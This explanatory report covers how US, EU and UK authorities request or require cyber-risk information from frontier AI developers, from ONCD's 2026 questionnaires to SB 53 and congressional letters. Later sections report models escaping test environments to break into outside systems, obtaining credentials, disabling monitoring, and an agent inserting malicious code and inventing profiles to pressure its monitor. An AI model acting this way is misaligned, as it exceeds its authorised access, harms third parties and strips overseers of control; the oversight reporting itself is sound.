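# Government information requests to frontier AI developers about cyber risk, compared with binding reporting rules

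## What is an information request, and how does it differ from a duty to report?

A government can learn what an AI company's systems can do to computer security through an information request, in which an official asks the company questions, or through a law that requires the company to report. Most requests are voluntary, so the company may lawfully leave them unanswered, but some rest on a legal power and carry a penalty for refusal. A reporting duty applies even if no one asks. The law describes an event or fact in advance, and a company that comes across it must notify an authority, usually within a set time.

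The companies concerned are frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines them differently. California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

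### One skill, two uses

Cyber capability is a model's ability to find, exploit or repair flaws in computer systems. A flaw that an attacker could use is a vulnerability, and a zero-day is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model finds a vulnerability by reading a program's code, identifying places where it might fail, and running the program to check. Attackers and defenders both do this work, but a defender then writes a repair (a patch), while an attacker writes an exploit, a working method for using the flaw.

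Offensive and defensive cyber skills are hard to separate. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic never specifically trained to exploit software vulnerabilities. That skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. This is awkward for lawmakers, because broad restrictions on offensive tools can slow the spread of defensive ones (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

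Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who gets the model first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US firms that had early access to Anthropic's model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that the company's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. This is good news for defenders, but Anthropic had chosen defenders to receive the model, so the result doesn't show what happens once attackers have an equally good one. Mosk's data also show when makers issued fixes, but not whether users installed them.

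### The announcement of April 7, 2026

The model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

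Outsiders could check little of this. Software makers had so far patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of the rest. For some they published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that the company could later use to prove what it had held. The models' abilities had also changed quickly. A month earlier the team had described Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. An official relying on material published in March would have been misinformed by April.

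David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and a critic of Anthropic, judged the company's cyber claims "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*), though some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Boak and O'Brien reported on April 17 that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to sound out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that the European Commission had been in talks with the company about models it had not released in Europe. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview itself. According to Mosk's summary, the model took over a simulated corporate network from start to finish in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending it.

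Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how a model did in internal tests, and much of that never leaves the company. Bengio and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. For example, after Anthropic disclosed that foreign hackers had used its AI for an espionage campaign in September 2025, US senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to ask when the company had notified the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, or the agencies ONCD works with.

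The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that to establish that a law covers such a model, a regulator needs facts about its computing power, abilities and use, but often cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

### Six instruments, from a briefing to a legal duty

The least demanding option is an informal briefing, in which people from the company talk to officials. Either side can suggest it, and nobody has to write anything down. The meeting Wiles planned with Amodei was an informal briefing.

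In a questionnaire, the government chooses the questions. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that ONCD sent technology companies 11 questions in April 2026, some about internal details that the companies were unlikely to share. In a published request for comment, an agency prints its questions in an official journal and anyone may reply. Because the agency usually publishes the replies, this method works better for gathering opinions about policy than for gathering confidential information.

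An agreement sets out in advance what the company will share and what the recipient may do with it. Shared material can include the model itself, so that government testers can examine it directly instead of relying on the company's account. The company can normally withdraw from the agreement.

A company is legally required to answer a compelled request. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models to check that they comply with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, and the European Commission's *Article 91* page adds that a "structured dialogue" may come first. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. Until enforcement began, the Commission's AI Office could only "engage informally",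 according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A provider that ignores a request, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under a standing reporting duty, a company must report without being asked. For example, SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident", a term the statute defines.

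| Instrument | Who starts | Trigger | Is the content fixed? | Deadline | Confidentiality | Permitted use of the answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal briefing | Either side | Interest or alarm | No | None | By understanding | Open, unless the parties agree limits | None |
| Questionnaire | Government | An official's decision to ask | Questions only | A requested date | Whatever the sender promises | Whatever the sender promises | None for silence |
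| Request for comment | Government | A policy in preparation | Questions only | A closing date | Replies usually public | Mainly policy-making | None for silence |
| Agreement | Both sides | The agreed occasion, such as a new model | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms | By its terms | Usually only the end of the arrangement |
| Compelled request (EU, Article 91) | European Commission | A wish to check compliance | By each request | In each request | Legal protection for trade secrets | The purpose stated in the request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
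| Standing duty (California, SB 53) | Developer | A critical safety incident | By statute | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Exempt from the public-records law | State review; may go to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

The mechanisms are ordered by legal force, but more force does not always produce more information. An official with the power to compel disclosure must already suspect something to request the right documents. Legislators who write a reporting duty must foresee the kind of event, because a company may withhold anything the definition does not cover. A briefing requires neither suspicion nor foresight from the government, but officials cannot count on getting one.

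### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It objects to using "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably, as people in this field often do.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, meant to prevent harm. It runs in several directions and depends on trust. The Forum's members share under a voluntary agreement that limits recipients to listed safety and security uses. Incident reporting starts only after a defined event and runs one way, from the company to an authority, for oversight. It is usually a legal obligation, though a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real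 time, and the developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of it. Receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them.

A government questionnaire doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Information flows one way, as in reporting, but the government can ask without an incident having occurred. The companies may get little in return, so the mutual benefit that sustains information sharing is weak.

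The Forum also argues that reporting of near misses and early warning signs should generally be voluntary, because broad mandatory triggers would overwhelm authorities with reports and discourage candour. The worry about volume is reasonable, but the position also suits the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports, and it largely lets companies decide which warnings a government receives.

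### An invented case

Suppose that on March 1, engineers at a large frontier developer are testing an unreleased model. The model finds a flaw in a file-compression library that runs on most of the world's servers, and writes a working exploit. The volunteers who maintain the library don't know about the flaw, and no attack has taken place. A government might want to know both that the library has this flaw and that the company has a model that can find and exploit such flaws, but it could easily learn one without the other.

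If the company follows the practice that Carlini and colleagues describe, its staff will check the finding, have outside professionals confirm it, and tell the maintainers. The details become public no later than 135 days after that, and no step involves a government.

The company could brief officials on both facts the same afternoon. It would choose how much to disclose and to which government.

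Whether a questionnaire revealed the discovery would depend on its timing and wording. Answers sent in February would predate the discovery, and nothing would oblige the company to update them. A question about how quickly the company repairs known flaws, one of ONCD's topics, would not cover it. Even an official who asked in April whether any model had exploited an unknown flaw might get a yes with no name attached, or no answer at all.

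No sensible company would describe an unpatched flaw in reply to a public request for comment. But the affected library's maintainers might tell officials how many AI-generated bug reports they can handle, which is useful information the developer could not provide.

Under an agreement, what the government learns depends on the terms. If government testers get the model before release, they can measure the capability themselves. They would probably not learn of this particular flaw unless the company had also agreed to share what its models find.

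The Commission could use Article 91 to demand the company's test results, and a company that left the exploit out would risk the fine. But the Commission would first have to think to request them. It is also unclear whether the company counts as a "provider" of this model, because the definition on the artificialintelligenceact.eu page depends on placing a model on the market, and the company has not released this one.

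That leaves the standing duty. Under SB 53 a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training has set), alters them or steals them, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury follows
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

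A successful exploit in a test laboratory does not require an incident report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes hazards from incidents. The model's ability to carry out the exploit is a hazard, a condition that can lead to incidents, whereas an incident, even a near miss, requires an event.

California might still learn something, but more slowly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, though they may redact them for cybersecurity. An official could learn from either summary that the model is good at breaking software, but it would probably not name the library.

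Now suppose the company releases the model, and in June an attack through the same flaw does more than $1 billion of damage, the law's threshold for catastrophe where fewer than 51 people die or are seriously injured. The company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. Even so, it might have an argument for not reporting, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, and a hacker may have steered this one step by step. If the company does report, the state's form must have room for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of these four entries is specifically for the date when the company first knew that its model could exploit the flaw.

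## What did the White House ask technology companies about AI and cyber attacks?

On April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ONCD emailed technology companies 11 questions and asked for answers by May 1. Cybersecurity Dive saw both the email and the questions. In the email, Jennifer Belair, who runs ONCD's external affairs, wrote that the White House was working with frontier AI labs on "shared approaches and protocols" for the problems of scaling the technology, and she thanked the recipient for its "collaboration to date".

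### The meeting and the second list

Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) first reported the story, relying on four people who knew of the discussions. On April 28, five days after Belair's email, White House cyber officials met about 30 industry representatives, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. They went over some of the questions and discussed a possible executive order on AI. Two of the four sources said attendees were asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. It is unclear whether the agreements also restricted what the government could do with the information.

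Politico also obtained a list of questions, but the wording and some of the subjects were different. ONCD therefore seems to have sent different lists to different companies, all with the same deadline.

| Subject | List seen by Cybersecurity Dive | List seen by Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive use of AI | Whether the company uses AI to detect and respond to attacks; how AI models fit into its software | Which systems the company has used AI to test |
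| Finding and fixing flaws | How quickly it can find and fix known vulnerabilities; what stands in the way of better security | Its "scanning and remediation priorities" |
| Critical systems | Which networks, hardware and software it cannot operate without; how it isolates them; what would happen if attackers got in | Nothing reported |
| Information sharing | Which channels it uses and where they have gaps; how to coordinate better with state and local governments | How best to share fixes with other companies and the government |
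| What to fix first | Nothing reported | Which widely used coding projects should have priority; how to get fixes to critical infrastructure without tipping off attackers |
| Government's role | The "most helpful role" for the federal government, with a public-private consortium as an example | The "most effective role for the government"; how to work together on efforts such as Project Glasswing |

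Nobody has published the names of the recipients, so it is unclear which questions the frontier developers got, if any. Belair's email referred to the frontier labs in the third person, which suggests that she was writing mainly to other technology companies. The second list of questions would suit a developer better, but Politico says only that it went to "some tech and cyber firms". Google and Microsoft both train models and run very large networks, so they could plausibly have received either list.

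### Why ONCD could only ask

Congress created ONCD in 2021. The U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security* places it within the Executive Office of the President, and its director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. He has almost no power of his own beyond hiring staff, according to Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*. He can recommend changes to other agencies' cyber budgets but can't require them, and the president must approve his plans for responding to incidents. None of these powers would let him force a company to answer a question.

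Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that a director's influence therefore depends on his standing with the president. The current director, Sean Cairncross, had that standing. A former national security official told Politico that the White House's top cyber priorities went through ONCD because Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, trusted him. Cairncross had less technical experience than his predecessors. He had been chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee, and he acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a technical background in cyber.

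He also had a small staff. Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026) reports that his team had roughly three dozen people, only a few of whom worked on policy, compared with nearly 100 people under President Biden. Frazier cites a budget for 85 full-time employees, and both figures could be right if many of the posts were empty. If 30 companies had each answered 11 questions, a few policy staff would have had to read 330 answers, many of them technical.

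### What a useful answer would have contained

The questions about defensive AI were the easiest to answer and probably the least informative, because almost any large technology company could say it uses AI to detect attacks. An official would learn more if the company described which jobs it gives to AI, how often a person checks the results, and which attacks the tools missed. A company could safely share most of this in general terms. Describing in detail how its AI models connect to its other software would be riskier, because it would show attackers what they could reach by manipulating a model.

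A company could report its speed of repair as the typical time between learning of a serious flaw and fixing it on every affected machine, along with the share of flaws still unfixed after a month. These figures would help an attacker very little as long as the company didn't name the flaws. But ONCD would have had to define when a flaw counts as fixed, since one company might count it when it writes a patch and another when the last customer installs it. The reported question was also about *known* vulnerabilities, whereas the alarm over Mythos Preview was about unknown ones.

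The questions about critical systems were by far the most sensitive. A full answer would name the systems a company cannot work without, explain what separates them from the rest of its network, and describe the damage a break-in would cause. Those details would be useful to an attacker, but the government also had a good reason to want them. If ten companies all depended on the same small supplier of login software, none of them could discover this from its own records, but an official with all ten answers could. The combined answers would also be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than any one company's reply. A cautious company might describe in writing only the kinds of systems it depends on and offer the details in person, if at all.

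Companies had much less to fear from questions about information sharing. The most helpful reply would follow one real flaw from discovery to repair and show where it was delayed, perhaps because a company found it in a competitor's product and waited weeks for a response. ONCD could probably have collected much of the more general advice through an open request for comment, since trade groups were willing to give it publicly. On May 14 ten trade associations, including TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, published the *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). They wanted the administration to revive a framework for joint meetings between agencies and infrastructure operators, work with Congress to renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and cut overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents. They did not mention ONCD's questions.

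The question about which coding projects to fix first was perhaps the best on either list, because AI tools were about to report more flaws than volunteer maintainers could repair. A good answer would rank projects by how many systems rely on them and how few people maintain them. It would also list the projects the company had already scanned, so that five companies wouldn't all examine the same one while another went unchecked. Naming those projects is sensitive, because one that a company has scanned but not yet helped to repair may well have unfixed flaws.

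ONCD asked about getting fixes out quietly, which is difficult because once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. A useful answer would include an order of distribution, for example hospitals and power companies first, and the number of people who could know about a fix before it leaked. Companies could safely discuss the procedure, but not the particular flaws still to be patched.

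The question "What is the most effective role for the government?" encourages companies to answer with a wish list, which is safe for them to give but hard to act on. The other version of the question was slightly better because it gave a public-private consortium as an example, so a company could say whether it would join one and on what terms.

None of the reported questions was about what a company's own models could do. To find that out, an official would ask how often a model produced a working exploit in testing, what help it had, and how it compared with the previous model. The official might also ask about unreleased models and who had access to released ones. By mid-May, House members were citing reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Cybersecurity Dive's account covers about nine of the 11 questions, so the others may have covered some of these topics.

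The White House also had other ways to learn about model capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had visited to discuss Mythos, and OpenAI told reporters that it had briefed the White House in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). ONCD may have deliberately left capabilities to these conversations. But in a briefing, each company chooses which tests to present and how, so officials can't easily compare the results. With a questionnaire, ONCD could have asked every developer the same questions about the same tests.

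### How the companies reacted

Politico's four sources said some industry representatives were confused by the questions and found several vague. Two of the sources said some representatives were also uncomfortable disclosing internal security practices to the government without a clear justification. ONCD could have reduced both the confusion and the discomfort by explaining how it planned to use the answers. For example, if a company knew that officials were listing software to repair, it could work out what "priorities" meant and judge whether they needed to know how it protects its own network.

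The criticism had grown harsher by mid-May, when four serving US officials and five industry representatives told Politico they doubted that Cairncross was up to the job. Some recipients thought the questions showed a poor understanding of AI and federal cyber policy. Two industry representatives said that at some meetings Cairncross gave a short introduction and left his chief of staff, Lara Smith, to run the rest. Smith, like Cairncross, had no background in technology or cyber policy. One official said that industry "has not received this thing well".

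All these critics spoke anonymously while agencies were arguing over the draft executive order, and some may have wanted ONCD to lose that argument. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said that Cairncross was doing "excellent work". The complaints about wording are easier to believe, because readers can see that some of the quoted questions are vague. It is unknown how many companies answered anyway.

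### Did the Paperwork Reduction Act apply?

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. OMB's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), covers voluntary as well as compulsory questionnaires. The agency must normally publish its plan, take public comments and obtain a control number to print on the form. It must also tell recipients that they needn't respond to a form without a valid number.

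Most agencies expect getting OMB clearance to take six to nine months, according to *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which an office within OMB maintains. OMB can clear an urgent request faster, but that approval lasts six months at most. ONCD gave companies eight days to answer. Neither Politico nor Cybersecurity Dive mentions an OMB control number.

ONCD probably counts as an agency under the Paperwork Reduction Act, because the definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 3502. Definitions* expressly includes the Executive Office of the President. ONCD might argue that it falls outside the Act because it mainly advises the president.

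It is harder to tell whether the same questions went to at least ten companies, the Act's threshold. About 30 industry representatives attended the April 28 meeting, so ten companies could plausibly have received the list that Cybersecurity Dive saw. But the Act counts only identical questions, and the two known lists differ in wording even where they overlap, with one referring to the government's "most effective" role and the other to its "most helpful" role. Sending each list to fewer than ten companies would not always avoid the Act, because OMB's rule presumes that the threshold is met if an agency questions all or most of an industry. There are only a few frontier developers, so a list sent to most of them might need clearance.

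OMB's rule also exempts facts and opinions that an agency gathers at, or in connection with, "public hearings or meetings". ONCD discussed some of its questions at a meeting, but that meeting was closed and involved non-disclosure agreements, so it doesn't seem public. Another exception covers intelligence activities, but nothing in the press reports suggests that the request was one. If ten companies received the same list of questions, ONCD probably needed clearance. Without the list of recipients, nobody outside the government can say whether ONCD broke the law.

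The legal point mattered little to the companies, because they were free to ignore the questions anyway. Clearance would still have helped them, because an agency that applies must publish a description of why it needs the information, how it proposes to use it and who is likely to respond. Some of the companies had wanted that kind of justification before they would talk about their internal security. But clearance would have delayed the questions by months, at a time when officials were worried about models already in use.

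### What came afterwards

ONCD does not appear to have published the answers or a summary of them, though it could have done so without naming companies. On March 11, before the Mythos announcement, OMB brought together agencies and technology companies to discuss AI in cyber defence, and ONCD officials helped lead the discussion. OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six conclusions from that day, including that weak basic security limits what AI tools can achieve. Without a similar summary of the answers to the April questions, outsiders can only compare the questions with what the government did next.

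In a May 13 letter posted by Rep. Latta's office, House members asked ONCD to convene agencies and industry to address the flaws that AI was finding. They also asked for clear criteria for expanding or limiting access to advanced models, a subject that the known questions to companies do not cover.

Of the later measures, the executive order of June 2 most closely matches the list that Politico obtained. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair first, and both tasks appear on the list. The dates make it doubtful that the companies' answers shaped the order. On April 15, eight days before the email, Cairncross had already said that more cybersecurity orders were coming "relatively soon" (Capelouto, 2026, *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming 'soon'*). Senior officials from several agencies had already reviewed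 a draft when Politico published its first story.

The companies' answers could still have influenced later drafts, because the first draft met so much resistance that the administration effectively discarded it. The officials who described this to Politico blamed privacy and legal problems that other agencies had raised, and did not mention the companies' replies. Frazier identifies Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the main force behind the order and cites reports that Cairncross was hesitant. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and requires it only to consult the national cyber director. What industry said at the April 28 meeting, where the order came up directly, may have had more influence than the written answers, but the participants have not said so publicly.

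ONCD wanted information from companies before Mythos was announced. In February the office was working on an AI security policy framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that in March Cairncross told a Washington audience he wanted companies to share what they were seeing so that the government could respond faster. He had written much the same to senators during his confirmation. The Mythos announcement helped prompt the April meeting and made the work more urgent, but ONCD would probably have asked companies for some of this information anyway.

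An open letter from industry, dated August 27, also appears to echo ONCD's questions. Its signatories, more than 200 companies by September 1, endorsed three measures of cyber defence: how much of a network it covers, how fast a company contains an attack, and whether its fixes work. The last two resemble ONCD's question about the speed of repair. But Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, does not connect the letter with ONCD, and security managers used such measures long before 2026. The signatories set themselves no binding targets, and Smith wanted corporate customers to enforce the measures through their own questionnaires.

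Cairncross continued to prefer voluntary cooperation. At the Black Hat security conference in August, he said that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours and called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information, according to CIO Dive (2026). On October 1, he was still warning against overregulation and asking industry to collaborate more closely, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

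## What have legislatures and other governments asked developers?

Some of the most detailed questions put to AI developers in 2026 came from members of the US Congress who had no power to demand answers. In August, House Democrats sent 23 questions to OpenAI and 17 to Anthropic after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies replied, but neither answered every question. Foreign governments more often asked for access to the models. Britain had access before release, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was still waiting for access to Anthropic's model in the summer.

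### When a subpoena can follow a letter

Any member of Congress can write to a company, but the company may ignore the letter. A subpoena, which is a binding order to testify or hand over documents, requires a committee's authority. Almost every House committee lets its chair issue one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Most Senate committees first require the consent of the ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. If someone defies a subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to rule that the person must comply.

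Members who do not chair a committee cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, however many of them sign a letter. A Justice Department opinion says they are entitled only to "voluntary cooperation". A letter from a chair is still a request, but the company has to consider that a subpoena might follow. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. The subpoena was unrelated to cyber risk and concerned the company's dealings with foreign governments about online speech rules.

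### Private briefings and a public hearing

The House Homeland Security Committee was asking about AI and hacking before Mythos. In November 2025 its chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to testify about the Chinese espionage campaign that used the company's coding tool, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber models. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the risk to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees the same week. Because the briefings were classified, the companies could discuss details they would not put in a public letter, but outsiders can't compare the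 two accounts or check them against later events. Garbarino said such meetings help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions", which is probably their best use.

The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a public hearing on June 4, two days after President Trump signed the executive order on AI and security. Four witnesses testified under oath, from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, the software security start-up Corridor and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. None worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, which had briefed the staff.

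Google's witness described a case in which criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day vulnerability and develop an exploit for it. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, calls this the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen, though the company expected that other such exploits were already in use. The testimony gave the subcommittee useful intelligence about attackers but little information about what Google's own models could do.

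Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said he would not advocate particular policies, but he asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls, which can make companies wary of sharing information. He also said that the new models' cyber skills followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. The leap between models in Anthropic's Firefox test is hard to reconcile with that claim, although steady progress in general skill can produce a sudden jump on a single test.

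Jack Cable, Corridor's chief executive, gave the hearing's most specific figure about Mythos when he said that software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). If the subcommittee was interested in that backlog, it had good reason to question Anthropic directly.

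### Letters that developers did not have to answer

In several letters about Mythos, members of Congress pressed the executive branch but did not ask the developers for anything. Thirty-five members from both parties signed the May 13 letter to Cairncross, which asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written response within 45.

In one of seven requests, the signatories of the letter posted by Rep. Latta's office asked for a process to detect sudden jumps in capability. For each model, officials would establish what kinds of flaw it could reliably find or exploit, and how much computation it needed for each useful exploit or patch. This could eventually have produced better questions for developers. None of ONCD's known questions to companies was that precise. The signatories also wanted secure ways for companies to share such results with the government.

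Other members of Congress sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth five questions about Mythos, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. They asked whether anyone had fixed the flaws the model found in systems the military relies on, and whether Anthropic had contacted the department. Senators Hassan and Ernst also sent their earlier letter about the espionage campaign to Cairncross.

### The letters after the July breaches

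On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own test records and on July 30 reported three break-ins by its models. Over the next six weeks, both companies received more pointed letters.

| Sent in 2026 | From | To | Request | Due | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
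| July 31 | Chair and ranking member of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | OpenAI | A briefing | No date | Through the committee |
| August 10 | 29 House Democrats | OpenAI | 23 questions and the test logs | August 24 | None |
| August 10 | 22 House Democrats | Anthropic | 17 questions and the test logs | August 24 | None |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal | OpenAI | Seven questions | September 24 | None acting alone |
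| September 10 | Senator Josh Hawley, chair of a Senate subcommittee | OpenAI | 16 questions and internal documents | October 1 | Through the committee, usually with the minority's consent |

The first letter was the shortest and probably the hardest to refuse. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, signed it as the subcommittee's leaders, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published it. In mid-August it was still the only request backed by a committee, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

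On August 4, a group of state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records of the incident because the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that many of them enforce. The letter from the state attorneys general (2026) did not ask for an explanation, but it put OpenAI on notice that the records could become evidence.

Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the August 10 letters, as Rozen reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The questions to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), were much more technical than ONCD's. The members asked how many previously unknown vulnerabilities the models had found during the tests, and whether Anthropic had told the software's maintainers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They also questioned Anthropic's explanation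 that its models had believed the internet was simulated. Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, so the members asked whether the company had any evidence besides that reasoning.

Perhaps the members' most valuable question was about events that hadn't made the news. They asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment, for example by obtaining credentials or switching off monitoring. They also asked how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. A regulator collecting reports of near misses would want much the same numbers.

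Anthropic replied on August 24, the due date, and OpenAI replied a week late. Anthropic acknowledged that its earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. It had started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, had not fully answered most of the questions, and had not addressed the question about events in the past year.

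OpenAI mainly cited material it or others had already published, including a conference talk, a blog post and an outside investigation. Casar wrote that OpenAI, too, had given no count for the past year, had not said whether it had told any government agency about the Hugging Face incident, and had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. A footnote in OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", which gave Casar something new to ask about.

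Casar is not a neutral judge of these replies, since a week later he was preparing to sponsor a bill to pause advanced AI development. But his list of gaps is specific, and readers can check it against both companies' answers, which his office linked to in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He set a new deadline of September 15, which he again had no power to enforce.

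In the first question of the letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), Blumenthal also asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. An OpenAI employee had told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while".

Hawley's inquiry was different because he chaired a subcommittee and called his letter the start of an investigation. He also sought internal communications, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Such records can show what managers knew and when, whereas a company's lawyers can draft answers to questions weeks later. Hawley objected that OpenAI had already "redacted many important details" from its public report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) says OpenAI first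 responded publicly by pointing to that report.

### What foreign governments asked for

Britain got the earliest access. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their launch, a minister told the House of Lords on June 16. The government then advised companies and regulators on the risks. Another member of the Lords objected that Anthropic had released the models even though the institute had found ways around their safeguards, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The member wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay a launch, which voluntary access had not given it.

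Testing can also reveal behaviour that no one thought to ask about. In August the institute reported that an agent running on Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had tried during a test to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the House Democrats' letter to Anthropic, the agent invented online profiles to pressure the person monitoring the project.

The European Commission waited much longer. It was already talking to Anthropic in April, and in late May its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to seek more information about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By then OpenAI was offering the Commission its own cyber model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that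 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme for Mythos, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

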